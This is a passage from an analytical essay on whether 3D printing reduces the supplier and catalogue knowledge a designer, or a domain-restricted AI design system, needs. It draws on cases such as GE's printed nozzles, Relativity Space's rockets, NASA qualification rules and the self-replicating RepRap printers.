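General Electric consolidated parts in a turboprop, a jet engine that drives a propeller. Brown reports that GE turned 855 parts into 12 printed components, which cut weight by 5% and fuel use by up to 20%. According to a caption, GE also eliminated vendors, but the caption doesn't include a number. The figures describe GE's own product, and Markforged and PTC, which sell printers and design software, supported the magazine's report. The figures are good evidence that GE merged many parts, but weaker evidence of how many vendors it eliminated.

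Engineers have a standard way of deciding which parts can merge. Dewhurst (2018), in *How Design-for-Assembly Helps Additive Manufacturing Succeed*, gives three questions to ask about each part:

1. Does it move relative to the other parts when the product is working?
2. Does it have to be of a different material, or isolated from the others?
3. Does it have to be separate so that someone can assemble the product or take it apart?

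If all three answers are no, the designer can in theory merge the part with a neighbouring one. Dewhurst has a financial interest in the method because he is an executive at Boothroyd Dewhurst, which sells software for this kind of analysis. The questions are still useful, and a domain-restricted AI could answer most of them from geometry and material properties.

Suppose the housing of the small water pump starts out as 19 pieces: a moulded body and cover, a sheet-metal motor bracket, a machined bearing holder, two hose connectors, a gasket between the body and the cover, and twelve screws. None of these moves while the pump runs. In a pump this small, the bracket and bearing holder can be plastic if the plastic is stiff enough, so they can become part of the body. The connectors can merge with the body and the cover.

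The cover has to stay separate so that the builder can put the impeller inside. That leaves a joint, which needs four of the screws and a gasket made of a softer material than the housing. The housing now has 7 pieces.

| Piece | Original source | After consolidation | What the designer must still know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Moulding company | Printed | The printer's design rules |
| Cover | Same moulding company | Printed | The printer's design rules |
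| Motor bracket | Sheet-metal workshop | Part of the body | Position of the motor's mounting holes |
| Bearing holder | Machine workshop | Part of the body | Outer diameter and width of the bearing |
| Two hose connectors | Seller of pipe fittings | Part of the body and cover | Size of the hose |
| Gasket | Seller of seals | Still bought | Sizes on sale, or how to cut one from sheet |
| Twelve screws | Hardware shop | Four still bought | Diameter and length |

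The original housing had six suppliers, while the printed one has three: the sellers of feedstock, seals and screws. If the builder has no printer, a service bureau replaces the feedstock seller.

The change looks smaller for the whole pump. The builder also has to buy a rod for the shaft, a bearing, a motor and a shaft seal. If the gasket seller also supplies the shaft seal, and the moulding company also made the original impeller, printing removes four suppliers and adds one, reducing the total from nine to six.

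Consolidation is also older than printing. Dewhurst describes how computer makers such as Dell and HP used it in the late 1980s and 1990s, mainly with moulded plastic. Abbott Diagnostics, a medical company, built fluid channels into acrylic supports and cut the number of hydraulic parts by 80%. In a more recent project, the development firm Datum3D halved the number of parts in a medical device, then made both printed and machined prototypes. The printed ones did not perform well enough for the tests, but the machined ones, which cost about 25% more, had the same reduced number of parts.

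Merging parts into one large part also means the owner has to replace more when something breaks. If the motor bracket breaks on the original pump, the owner can replace just the bracket, but on the printed pump the owner has to replace the whole body, including the undamaged bearing pocket and outlet.

### A file instead of a spare part

Manufacturers usually make spare parts while the tooling is still in place and then store them, sometimes for decades. The logistics company DHL believes that excess and rarely used stock can make up more than 20% of a company's inventory, according to Brown. If a company can print a part, it can store the file instead and print the part when somebody needs it.

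Porsche built only 292 of its 959 sports cars. When spares ran out, it used the old tooling to make a small batch. In 2018 it announced that it would scan several parts and print them on demand instead. The delivery company UPS also planned to print parts on demand for industrial customers, after finding that many of the parts in its 1,000 local warehouses moved very slowly or not at all. A UPS executive said the company could take an order at 5 p.m., spend seven hours printing the part, and deliver it anywhere in the United States by 8 the next morning.

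The consulting firm PwC surveyed 38 German manufacturers, and half of those it interviewed doubted that printing would save them money on logistics. Brown notes that bearings, motor windings and brake pads are always in demand, so the money spent stocking them comes back quickly. A printable file is most useful for odd-shaped parts that customers rarely order.

In a more ambitious example, Captain Matthew Friedell of the US Marine Corps told Brown that two spare water pumps can only replace water pumps, but eight pounds of aluminium powder could become 300 different parts. That is about 12 grams a part, so he must have meant small ones. A part printed from the powder might replace a pump's broken lever, but not its motor.

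A designer who specifies a special moulded clip risks making the product impossible to repair once the clip's maker closes. If the clip is printed instead, anyone with the stored file, a suitable printer and the right material can replace it. The file has to record what material to use and how to finish the clip, as well as its shape, and somebody will still have to be selling that material in twenty years.

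### Relativity Space's retreat from printing

Relativity Space, an American rocket company, tried to gain these advantages by printing almost a whole rocket. *Relativity Space*, its profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, promises "a radically simplified supply chain". The company told IEEE Spectrum that its first rocket, Terran 1, had about a tenth as many parts as comparable rockets and that printed parts made up over 85% of its mass. No existing printer was large enough, so Relativity built its own, according to Hackaday's *Relativity Space Changes Course On Path To Orbit* (2025).

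Terran 1 flew once, in March 2023, and did not reach orbit. SpaceNews reported that the printed structure survived the greatest aerodynamic forces of the ascent, but that the upper-stage engine failed to reach full power after its main valves opened too slowly. Less than a month after the flight, Relativity retired the rocket to concentrate on the much larger Terran R.

Relativity also decided to use traditional metalworking to get its new rocket, Terran R, to market sooner, as Bruno reported in *3D-Printing Startup Relativity Space Pivots With Aluminum Manufacturing*. The company still tried to print the domes that close the ends of the propellant tanks, but internal documents seen by the news site Ars Technica mentioned a "large buckling event" in a printed dome, according to Behind the Black's *New questions raised about the rocket startup Relativity*.

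By March 2025 an outside company was supplying Relativity with conventional domes made of an aluminium-lithium alloy. Relativity had also outsourced the fairing, the shell that protects the satellites during launch, and was buying ready-made pressure vessels (NASASpaceflight, 2025). In a video about the new rocket, Relativity said that printing the body and fairing of Terran 1 had taken too long and cost too much, according to Behind the Black's *Relativity provides detailed video update on the development of its Terran-R rocket*.

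Fabbaloo's *Relativity Shares Major Update on Terran R* (2025) says that Relativity still used two kinds of metal printing throughout its work on engines. The company's head of propulsion told NASASpaceflight that printing let engineers quickly change and retest the combustion chamber, injector and pump. These parts have complicated shapes and kept changing, which are good reasons to avoid tooling. A tank wall, by contrast, is a large, plain cylinder that a factory can make fairly easily from aluminium sheet.

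Relativity's technology chief, Kevin Wu, called manufacturing methods "a trade like anything else on the vehicle". He said the decision for parts such as the domes and fairings had to balance engineering, supply chain, manufacturing and the wider business. By then the company had $2.9 billion of signed launch orders and wanted to fly soon. An AI system given only the physics might have found that the domes were likely to buckle, but it couldn't have accounted for the waiting customers or another company's ability to supply good domes.

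Customers have not objected to the change. NASA made Terran R available for its own missions in September 2026 (Taveau, 2026, *NASA Adds Relativity Space’s Terran R to Launch Services Contract*).

### Studies of whole supply chains

Khajavi and colleagues set out to test the common belief that printing simplifies supply chains. They compared three products before and after a change to printing, using interviews for two of them and public information for the third. Their measure of complexity multiplies several counts together:

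`complexity = items × markets × countries × processes × (inventories + factories + customers + employees) / revenue`

"Items" are the separate things a company must track, such as parts and materials. The researchers count suppliers together with factories. They then divide the figure for the old supply chain by the figure for the printed one. A result above 1 means printing made the chain simpler.

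| Product | Items | Processes | Inventories, factories and suppliers | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE fuel nozzle | 24 → 3 | 7 → 3 | 26 → 4 | Simpler |
| ABB mould insert | 6 → 7 | 5 → 6 | 10 → 12 | Slightly more complex |
| Launzer action figures | 6 → 2 | 3 → 1 | 8 → 4 | Depends on the assumptions |

GE used to weld its jet-engine fuel nozzles together from 20 parts, and it now prints each nozzle in a single piece. It no longer needs the casting, cutting and welding steps, or the stocks of half-finished parts between them. This is part consolidation at its most successful, but this account of the old supply chain is a reconstruction from public data on an earlier engine, and it assumes that each of the 20 parts was made separately.

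ABB, an electrical equipment company, used 3D printing to make a better insert for the mould that forms a plastic cable grommet, a small cone that protects a cable. The printed insert had cooling channels that followed the shape of the part, which cut the time to mould each grommet from 60 seconds to 20. But ABB still needed a moulding subcontractor, and now also needed a printing company and a source of metal powder.

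ABB had trouble finding suitable suppliers to print its inserts. The first inserts from a service bureau in China were weak and visibly cracked, so the company changed the material and ordered again. The inserts also needed heat treatment and surface finishing to reach the right dimensions. Productivity improved, but the people running the project had to learn more about suppliers than before.

Launzer's supply chain had fewer steps than that of a traditional design studio, which has a figure sculpted, moulded and painted. The researchers would call it simpler only with qualifications, because a shop that sells single figures may differ from a traditional studio in its customers, the countries it sells to and its income.

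The formula exaggerates small changes because it multiplies the counts. ABB's extra item and extra process raise its score by 40% even without counting the new supplier, yet the researchers describe the increase as slight. The counts are more informative than the ratio. Three cases can't establish how often printing simplifies a supply chain, but the ABB case shows that it doesn't always do so.

By 2019, most of the wider research on 3D printing predicted that supply chains would become shorter and simpler, but it relied largely on practical experience, and few of the articles had rigorous evidence. It also described companies that use 3D printing as depending less on component suppliers and more on material suppliers. Many of these companies send the work to a service bureau because they don't have enough of it to keep their own machine busy.

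### Fewer suppliers and less to know

The number of suppliers is a poor measure of what a designer needs to know. In the pump example, printing the hose connectors removes the supplier of pipe fittings, but the designer still needs to know the hose size from a catalogue. Reducing twelve screws to four saves the builder some work but may not reduce what the designer needs to know, since all twelve could have been the same size.

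Removing the moulding company saves much more. The designer no longer needs to know its prices or minimum order, and follows the rules for the printer instead of the rules for moulded shapes. This fits the first step of the argument for printing, that it replaces supplier facts with process facts. GE made the same exchange on a larger scale when it brought nozzle production into its own factory. It dealt with fewer companies, but its engineers had to learn to print metal reliably.

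A builder can also cut the number of suppliers to one without printing anything, by paying a contract manufacturer to buy all the parts and assemble the pump. The designer still has to choose a motor that exists, so the need for catalogue knowledge hardly changes.

Having fewer suppliers can make each one more important. When six companies supply the original housing, losing the bracket maker affects only the bracket. If every printed part uses the same powder and its maker changes the recipe, the builder may have to retest them all. A domain-restricted AI could work from the powder's measured strength and melting point without knowing who sells it, but somebody would have to notice the change and give the system new measurements.

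## What a designer must know about the printing process

The second step of the argument for printing is that a printer's rules are safe to teach a domain-restricted AI because they are physical facts. Many are physical facts, but others describe a single machine, and some describe what an inspector or a customer will accept.

Printers have their own limits, which come from building in layers, but companies that sell printing sometimes suggest that there is little to learn. Writing for one such company, GoEngineer, Reid argues in *Design cost out by increasing part complexity* that printing reverses the usual rules because pockets and holes save time instead of adding to it. He is right about milling, where every pocket takes cutting time and wears the cutter, whereas a printer leaves the pocket empty.

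### Filament, resin and metal powder

A filament printer melts a plastic thread and pushes it through a nozzle, which moves to draw one layer of the part. The plastic cools and sticks to the layer below, and then the nozzle draws the next layer on top. Most cheap desktop printers work this way.

A resin printer hardens liquid resin with light. In the common desktop type, a plate dips into a shallow tank, and light shining through the tank floor hardens a thin layer of resin against the plate. The plate lifts, fresh resin flows underneath, and the part grows hanging upside down. Afterwards the builder washes off the remaining liquid and finishes hardening the part under ultraviolet light.

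The main metal process is laser powder bed fusion. A blade spreads a thin layer of metal powder over a plate, and a laser melts the powder wherever the part should be solid. The plate then drops slightly and the blade spreads the next layer. At the end, the part is welded to the plate and buried in loose powder.

### Limits on shape

A filament printer can't draw on air, so each line of plastic needs something beneath it. If a wall leans outward, every layer sticks out past the one below by a small step:

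`step = layer height × tan(angle from vertical)`

Gebre, Cristofolini and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Geometry and Size on Precision and Accuracy*, tested a desktop printer with a 0.4-millimetre nozzle and 0.16-millimetre layers. On such a printer, each layer of a wall leaning 45 degrees from vertical extends 0.16 millimetres past the layer below, so more than half of each line of plastic is still supported. At 70 degrees, each layer extends 0.44 millimetres, which is more than the width of the line, and the plastic would droop. Designers commonly keep walls within 45 degrees of vertical. Thinner layers allow a greater lean, since 0.1-millimetre layers reduce the overhang at 70 degrees to 0.27 millimetres.

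Beyond the limit, the printer has to build supports, temporary columns that leave a rough surface. The builder must be able to reach them to break or cut them away later.

The nozzle also limits how thin a wall can be. The minimum is one printed line, but designers usually ask for at least two, which is 0.8 millimetres with this nozzle. A pump housing that has to hold water may need more.

Shrinkage makes small features harder to print accurately than large ones. Gebre and colleagues printed upright cylinders from 10 to 50 millimetres across, and all of them came out between 0.108 and 0.149 millimetres too narrow. The error was 1.08% of the smallest diameter but only 0.26% of the largest. The researchers did not measure holes, but they expect holes to come out too small as well, because earlier studies found this. A 2-millimetre screw hole that shrank by 0.13 millimetres would lose more than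 6% of its width.

| Limit | Filament | Resin | Metal powder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning walls | Need supports beyond about 45 degrees | Need supports to hold the hanging part | Need supports that also anchor the part and carry heat away |
| Thin walls | At least one or two lines of plastic | Must survive the pull when each layer peels off the tank floor | Must survive the heat and the spreading blade |
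| Closed hollows | May contain supports that nobody can remove | Trap liquid resin | Trap powder |
| Distortion | Corners lift off the plate as the plastic cools | Resin shrinks as it hardens | Stress locked into the metal can bend the part |

Shrinkage matters most for large parts. Each new layer shrinks as it cools and pulls on the layers below. In metal, much of this pull remains in the finished part as residual stress, and the part may bend when the builder cuts it off the plate. In plastic, the corners may lift during printing. Spitaels, Nieto Fuentes and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Evaluation of Dimensional Machine Performance in Additive Manufacturing*, warn that the risk of warping rises with the length of the part's layers. They gave their test pieces a base 5 millimetres thick to prevent warping and rounded the edges to reduce the stress.

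A part also has to fit inside the printer. The machine Gebre and colleagues used can print a cube 256 millimetres on a side, and the one Spitaels and colleagues used has a build space of 223 by 223 by 205 millimetres. A designer has to split a larger housing into pieces, which brings back some of the joints and screws that part consolidation removed.

### Which way up to print

A printed part is usually weakest where one layer meets the next. In *Anisotropic Mechanical Property Variance Between ASTM D638-14 Type I and Type IV*, Laureto and Pearce (2018) pulled plastic bars until they broke, some printed lying flat and others standing up. The pull separated the layers of the upright bars, which were on average 47.9% weaker than the flat ones.

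This creates a conflict in the pump, whose hose connector is now part of the housing and sticks out sideways. If the builder prints the housing in its normal position, the connector needs supports, but its layers run along its length, so it holds up well when the hose is tugged. If the builder turns the housing so that the connector points up, the connector needs no supports but loses about half its strength. The best orientation for the connector may also be wrong for the bearing pocket. A separate connector would avoid this problem, because the builder could print or buy it independently of the housing.

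Laureto and Pearce suggest splitting a part so that each piece can be printed in its best orientation, or running a threaded metal rod through it. Both work, but splitting the part adds a joint, and the designer has to buy the rod.

A domain-restricted AI could handle all of this. The step formula is geometry, and the AI could treat the weakness between layers as a material property, as a carpenter allows for the grain in wood.

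### A seat for a bearing

Suppose a common bearing with an outer diameter of 22 millimetres sits in a round pocket in the pump's printed housing. If the pocket is too wide, the bearing can shift and let the impeller rub against the housing. If it is too narrow, the builder has to force the bearing in, which may crack the plastic or squeeze the bearing until its balls no longer roll freely.

For a machined metal housing, an engineer might ask for a hole between 22.000 and 22.021 millimetres in diameter. ISO 286, the international system of tolerances, grades that range as IT7, with lower numbers meaning tighter ranges. Gebre and colleagues list milling and turning at IT7 to IT10, while their desktop printer achieved IT9 to IT14, depending on the size and direction of the measurement. For a length of 24 millimetres, which is in the same size class as the bearing, the printer needed a range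 of 0.25 to 0.28 millimetres, 12 or 13 times as wide as the fit allows.

The comparison is a little harsh, because the researchers chose a range that only about 66 parts in a million should fall outside, and most parts are much closer to the middle. If the errors follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about an eighth of the range, or 0.035 millimetres. A designer who got the average exactly right could then expect roughly one part in four to fall within the 0.021 millimetres. Someone making a single pump might accept those odds and try again if the first pocket failed.

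However, the pocket must be round as well as the right size. The upright cylinders in the same test deviated from a true cylinder by 0.075 millimetres on average, more than three times the whole allowance. A small plastic pump can tolerate a looser fit than a metal machine, but few builders could count on a good seat straight from the printer.

One solution is to machine the hole after printing. The designer draws it at 21.5 millimetres, and the builder enlarges it to 22. If the print is up to 0.15 millimetres off in either direction, the cutter has between 0.35 and 0.65 millimetres to remove. Spitaels and colleagues say that, for finishing in general, nobody can decide how much extra material to leave without knowing how accurate the printer is. The builder also needs a lathe, a workshop, or a 22-millimetre reamer (a tool for finishing holes to an exact size), so machining the hole may add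 a supplier even though printing the housing removed one.

The designer can also make the seat flexible by drawing the pocket too wide, at 22.4 millimetres, and adding thin ribs inside that narrow it to 21.8. After a correction for average shrinkage, an error of 0.14 millimetres either way puts the opening between the rib tips at 21.66 to 21.94, so the bearing always touches the ribs and pushes them back slightly. This needs no extra tools, but the ribs hold the shaft less rigidly than a solid seat, and plastic under constant pressure slowly relaxes, especially when warm.

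The cheapest way to find the right pocket size is to test and adjust. The builder prints a small plate with pockets drawn at 22.0, 22.1, 22.2 and 22.3 millimetres, tries the bearing in each, and tells the designer which one held it best. This is convenient for a domain-restricted AI because the answer is a single number that contains no market information, and the system doesn't need to know who made the printer.

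The number applies only to that printer, material and print direction. Even simple rules about accuracy don't transfer well between printers that use the same plastic and the same basic process. Vertical dimensions were the most accurate on the printer that Spitaels and colleagues tested, but on the one that Gebre and colleagues tested, the vertical direction was less precise than the other two for small sizes.

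### The printer makes the material

A 3D printer makes the solid material while it forms the part, so the material's strength depends on the machine, the settings, the batch of feedstock and even the shape of the part. Shape matters because a small layer has less time to cool before the printer adds the next one. A workshop that machines a steel bracket, by contrast, starts with a bar whose strength the steelmaker has already measured, and cutting the bar hardly changes that strength.

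Laureto and Pearce's tests show how much the strength of parts printed on cheap machines can vary. Each of 47 people built a printer from the same plans, chose a brand of filament and printed nine bars. They could also choose settings such as temperature, speed and layer height, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.5 millimetres. The strongest bars reached 61.6 megapascals, close to the figure of about 66 for the same plastic in solid form. But strength could vary dramatically between settings that all gave good-looking parts. The researchers had already thrown out bars with visible faults, so a builder can't find the weak ones just by looking. At matching settings, the smaller of two standard bar shapes was also between 4.4% and 17% stronger than the larger.

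Industrial metal printers are much more consistent, as long as the parts get the same treatment after printing. *Laser Powder Bed Fusion of Ti-6Al-4V* (Schur, 2023) compares identical sets of titanium bars that six organisations printed on the same model of printer, with powder from one batch. Among machines whose bars had the same heat treatment, strength varied by only 1 to 2%, about as little as in conventionally manufactured titanium, but how far the bars stretched before breaking varied by up to 12.6%.

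Each percentage is the standard deviation divided by the average. An engineer who wants a value that nearly every part will exceed might subtract three standard deviations from the average. That would reduce the usable strength by at most 6%, but the usable stretch by as much as 38%. A designer who knew only the averages might expect the metal to bend when it would snap.

Schur also found differences that a specification for the printer would not have revealed. One of the six machines left gaps where the powder had not fully melted, as many as 300 per cubic centimetre. Metal from another machine grew weaker over the builds, possibly because its laser spot had changed size. On some machines, bars from the middle of the plate had the smallest pores. But reusing the powder did no measurable harm over six builds. Each machine was at a different manufacturer's site, so the comparison included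 ordinary differences in how companies run their equipment (Montelione, Schur and colleagues, 2025, *Powder reuse and variability in laser powder bed fusion additive manufacturing*).

Some engineers, such as McMillan, Hamid and colleagues, are more optimistic. In *A Cross-Functional Approach to Metal Additive Manufacturing in Enterprise*, they describe a project at IBM and claim that a properly calibrated machine can make the same part anywhere from the same file. Schur's strength figures partly support this claim. But all six organisations had the same model of printer, the same powder and a detailed written procedure, and one machine still produced metal with gaps in it. Proper calibration must therefore involve much more than matching these things. Owners of the same model may not even be able to use identical settings, because some makers sell different levels of access to them.

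Other materials present the same difficulty as titanium. In *Large-scale interlaboratory study along the entire process chain*, 32 research institutions compared six metal and plastic powders, recording 69 properties of the powder, 15 settings for each print and 78 features of the finished parts. They still describe consistent results as a challenge for the technology. A design system would have to account for many of these quantities to predict a part's strength from first principles, so it is easier to print test bars on the chosen machine and break them to measure their strength.

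### After the print

A printed metal part needs a lot of post-processing before use. The builder usually heats it to relieve residual stress, cuts it from the plate, removes the supports and machines the surfaces that must fit other parts. Parts for demanding uses may also go through hot isostatic pressing, which squeezes them in hot gas to close internal pores.

In a later stage of the titanium project, Arola, Ramulu and colleagues measured the effect of the pressing (*Characterizing Mechanical Property Variability in Ti6Al4V produced by Laser Powder Bed Fusion*, 2025). They relieved the stress in their bars at 745°C for two hours, then pressed some of them at 815°C and about 1,900 times atmospheric pressure. They then loaded and unloaded all the bars repeatedly until the metal broke. Bars from the first organisation lasted an average of 233,000 cycles without pressing and 593,000 with it.

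Pressing also made the bars from the two machines more alike. Before pressing, upright bars from the second organisation lasted 41% longer than those from the first. After pressing, the gap was 8%. This compares only two machines, but it agrees with Schur's finding that heat treatment, rather than the printer, caused the largest differences in strength and stretch.

The pressed bars broke at specks of foreign material, mostly carbon and tungsten, and no longer at pores. Arola and colleagues could not tell whether the specks came from the powder or the machine. To explain the breaks fully, somebody would have to ask the powder maker how it produces and handles the powder, or try a different supplier.

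Post-processing changes the design too. A part that needs machining must have extra material and somewhere to clamp it. If a part needs pressing in a furnace, the builder will probably have to send it to a specialist, since few workshops own a suitable one. The designer can allow for the physical requirements of these steps, but somebody has to know that the steps are available.

### Qualification at NASA

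A builder can test a bench pump by filling it with water and running it for a day. NASA can't test a spacecraft valve that way and then assume that the next copy will be as good. It relies on qualification, in which tests and records show that a machine, a material and a procedure reliably give acceptable parts. The rules are in NASA's *Additive Manufacturing Requirements for Spaceflight Systems* (2021), which contains 115 requirements for parts on crewed missions. In outline, an organisation has to do the following:

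1. Write a control plan for all its printing work, backed by a quality system and a separate plan for equipment, buildings and staff training.
2. Define a material process, which covers the feedstock, the printing and the post-processing, and qualify it by testing printed samples.
3. Build up a record of the material's properties over several batches, and work out from it the values that designers may use.
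4. Write a production plan for each part, with its class and the reasons for believing that it is strong enough.
5. Make a trial part and pass a readiness review before starting production.
6. Print test samples during production, known as witness specimens, to check that the process has not drifted.

The third step reverses the usual order of design. An engineer working in ordinary aluminium can look up its strength in a handbook on the first day. With a printed alloy, the organisation may have to choose a printer and test the metal before the engineer has a reliable figure for its strength.

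The qualification doesn't automatically extend to a second printer of the same model. In its companion standard on equipment, revalidated in January, NASA (2026) calls qualification on each machine essential and compares it to how the aerospace industry already qualifies welding. Schur's results suggest why this is needed, since testing five of the six machines would have revealed nothing about the gaps in the metal printed by the sixth.

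The aviation industry takes a similar approach. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Additive Manufacturing Best Practices Report* recommends established qualification methods, with extra attention to problems specific to printing. Companies that hold official approvals for their designs helped write the report, which offers its recommendations as a possible basis for showing that a part complies with regulations, though a regulator still has to agree.

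### How much of this is physics

The facts in this section fall into three groups: general physics, the behaviour of a particular machine, and the decisions of institutions.

| Fact | Kind | How a design system could get it |
|---|---|---|
| A steep overhang has nothing beneath it | General physics | From geometry |
| A closed hollow traps powder | General physics | From geometry |
| Plastic and metal shrink as they cool | General physics | From textbooks |
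| This printer makes a 20-millimetre cylinder 0.147 millimetres too narrow | One machine | From a measurement |
| This machine's metal has become weaker since last month | One machine, at one time | From repeated tests |
| The powder maker does not guarantee a minimum strength | Institution | From a person who has read the terms |
| The customer wants proof that this particular machine is qualified | Institution | From the customer or the contract |

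The facts in the first group fit the argument for printing, because they are true of any printer of the same type and could be put in a short list like Conway's two pages for chips.

Facts about one machine are also physical, but the system can't derive them from general principles, and they go out of date. A developer could supply them as a table of measurements labelled "printer A" and "material B", though someone would have to keep measuring. A chip factory does this for its customers, but desktop printer owners usually have to do it themselves, and many will rely on the supplier's data sheet instead.

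Data sheets are less dependable than they look. *Mechanical Properties of Austenitic Stainless Steel Made by Additive Manufacturing* discusses a powder supplier's sheet that lists typical and minimum strengths. The sheet gives the typical values an uncertainty of ±50 megapascals without explaining what that represents, and the supplier guarantees neither the typical nor the minimum values. An automated system could mistake the minimum for a physical limit, whereas a human engineer would more likely recognise the disclaimer as a company protecting itself, and order tests.

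Facts about institutions are the real exception to the second step. A designer who doesn't know how inspectors work might put a long curved channel inside a part, where nobody can check for cracks. NASA could then refuse to fly the part even if it were sound, for much the same reason that nobody could build the pump with the 7.3-millimetre shaft.

People can translate many of these demands into physical terms before giving them to the system. An engineer might tell it to assume a certain strength, keep every internal surface within reach of an inspection tool, and leave room on the plate for witness specimens. The system could then design an acceptable part without any information about NASA. Drexler's specification generator would do much the same job as the engineer.

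The translation is harder when the requirements are negotiable. NASA allows its requirements to be adapted for uncrewed missions, and a project may be able to argue that a lightly loaded bracket needs fewer tests than a fuel valve. McMillan and colleagues brought purchasing and supply-chain staff into their design sessions at IBM, where the group negotiated its criteria for choosing which parts to print. Whoever does the translating in these cases needs to know which requirements are fixed and which the other side might relax, and they can't learn that by measuring the printer.

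## What still has to be bought

A 3D printer that prints its own parts seems the machine most likely to do without suppliers. Adrian Bowyer, a mechanical engineer at the University of Bath, started the RepRap project (short for "replicating rapid prototyper") in 2005 to develop one. The project gave its designs away so that anyone who owned a RepRap could print most of another one for a friend.

### The printer that was meant to print itself

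In May 2008, Darwin, the first version of the RepRap 3D printer, printed a full set of its own printable parts. A couple of hours later, the machine built from those parts printed a belt tensioner. Printable parts made up 48% of the machine's parts, not counting fasteners. The builder still had to buy motors, sensors, control chips and threaded rods.

In *RepRap*, Sells, Smith and colleagues describe everything the machine could not print as standard materials and components "available everywhere in the world". The design relied on this claim about markets. The claim was less true in South Africa, where the engineer Quentin Harley found the components of existing designs scarce and fairly expensive. He therefore designed a printer with a different mechanism, the RepRap Morgan, which positions its nozzle with a jointed arm that swings in a horizontal plane. An AI system that knew only physics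 would have had no reason to choose the arm, but it might have done so if someone had told it which components a builder in South Africa could get.

Garth Minette, an American designer, tried to eliminate as many bought parts as he could from the RepRap Snappy. He replaced belts and most of the bearings with printed toothed bars and gears, and made the pieces snap together so that the builder would need few screws. How much of the Snappy a printer can make depends on the method of counting:

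| Measure | Printed share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 73% | The whole machine |
| Number of pieces | 78% | 86 of 110 pieces, version 1.1c |
| Cost | About 19% | $40 of plastic in a total of just under $216, version 3 |

The share by volume comes from Hackaday's *The Most Self-Replicating RepRap Yet* (2015), the count of pieces from Guinness World Records' *Most 3D-printed 3D printer*, and the costs from RepRap's *Snappy 3*. These sources cover different versions of the printer, but the gap between the printed parts' share of the volume and their share of the cost is too wide for that to explain. The gap exists because the bought parts are small and expensive compared with the printed ones.

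The number of different kinds of bought part is a better guide than any of these measures to how much the designer has to know about parts on sale. Version 3 of the Snappy needs six kinds (motors, electronics, a glass plate, screws, nuts and one bearing), although "electronics" covers several items. Printing another fifty brackets would raise the printed share without shortening this list.

Minette explained in ASME's *Making a Self-Replicating 3D Printer* that a printer that prints in plastic can't make its own nozzle, because the hot plastic flowing through the nozzle would melt it. A metal printer could make the nozzle, but then the builder would need a metal printer.

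According to *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, a thesis on the first RepRap, the share of itself that the printer can make could rise to 67% in the near future. Three more tool heads, for resin, conductive alloy and flexible polymer, could bring it to 94%. The thesis placed self-manufacture of motors, cable, solenoids, the heating element and some electronic components in the far future.

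The RepRap project succeeded in spreading printers. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) estimated in *RepRap* that there were about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. But by 2016, according to Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong*, only a tiny fraction of owners were printing printers for other people. A factory-made model cost much less than printing one set of parts and buying the rest, so owners often bought even the parts they could have printed.

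### Closure

Engineers who study self-copying machines use the term closure for the share of a machine's parts that the machine can make. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) cites early studies of space factories that considered 90 to 96% closure attainable. People call the remaining parts "vitamin parts", because humans can reproduce but have to get vitamin C from food.

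If closure is measured by mass, a simple formula gives the saving on cargo:

`reduction in imports = 1 / (1 − closure)`

At 90% closure, each new factory needs a tenth of the cargo it would otherwise need, and at 96% it needs a twenty-fifth. That saving is very valuable on the Moon, but it doesn't reduce what the designer needs to know by the same factor, because the last few per cent include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, whose data sheets are far longer than those of a bracket or a panel.

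Closure also requires a factory to make enough of every part, and to make them fast enough, according to a NASA study that Freitas co-edited in 1980. In the study's procedure, designers fill each gap by adding a machine. The factory may be unable to make some of the new machine's parts, so the designers may have to add another.

Microchips are the hardest parts to make instead of buy. Freitas and Merkle estimate that chipmaking equipment weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips it produces. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) therefore treats nearly full closure, where a system makes almost all of its own parts, as vastly easier than full closure. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes a spacecraft that would copy much of itself but bring laser optics, circuitry, cables and the electrical parts of its actuators from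 Earth.

A fabricator that bought nothing would have to make everything from raw material. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* lists mining, chemical processing, the manufacture of every part, and quality control as the work this would add. Such a system is possible in principle, since the factories of the United States can together make more factories. But a designer who depended on no suppliers would need process knowledge covering most of industry.

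Even proposals for building things atom by atom have limits. Freitas and Merkle suggest that a first molecular assembler should handle only carbon and hydrogen, which reduces the number of atomic combinations to analyse. A cluster of four atoms has 16 possible combinations if there are two elements to choose from, but about 100 million (100⁴) if there are about 100. Freitas and Merkle would also keep the device simple by supplying its power and control signals from outside.

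Drexler and his co-authors imagined a later stage of this technology in a chapter on the Foresight Institute's website. Their fictional company, Desert Rose Industries, is a married couple who can make almost anything with a dozen vats. The couple still keep a container labelled "PREFAB MOTORS", and they use mostly prefabricated parts because this is faster and keeps the plant small. Some come from West Coast factories, and machines on site make others in advance. An emergency shelter needs a few hundred kinds of prefabricated parts.

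The couple could manage without any one supplier because they could make the missing part themselves, so a designer working for them would need little market knowledge. But a designer who wanted the shelters built in an afternoon would still need catalogue knowledge, because they would have to know which few hundred parts were in the warehouse.

### Chips, bearings, seals, batteries and optics

Today's printers can make some version of many bought parts, but the printed version is usually much worse, for reasons that depend on the kind of part.

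Chips need extremely pure materials and features thousands of times smaller than a line of printed plastic. Wiring is easier to print, and the RepRap project expects future versions of its printer to make their own circuitry, though not their chips. Fraunhofer IWU's *Integrating Electrical Functions Directly into Components via 3D Printing* describes a drone housing whose built-in conductors let it also serve as the circuit board. This removes a board maker from the supply chain, but not the chip makers.

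A ball bearing needs hard steel and nearly perfect spheres. The balls in an ordinary bearing are usually round to within a micrometre, while the upright plastic cylinders that Gebre and colleagues printed deviated by an average of 75 micrometres. A printer can make a plain sleeve for a shaft to turn in, which is good enough for a slow or lightly loaded machine but has more friction and wears faster than a ball bearing.

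Seals have to be soft, smooth and the right size. Printers can use rubbery materials, but the ridges between layers let water through, and a ridged surface wears badly against a turning shaft. The gasket in the pump's cover is easier to replace than the shaft seal, because a builder can cut a flat gasket from rubber sheet with a knife.

Batteries are difficult to print because of their chemistry. A lithium-ion cell contains thin, even coatings of several materials and a liquid that moisture damages, so factories assemble the cells in very dry air and seal them. A bench pump can run on a mains power supply instead of a battery, which a drone can't do, but somebody has to buy the power supply too.

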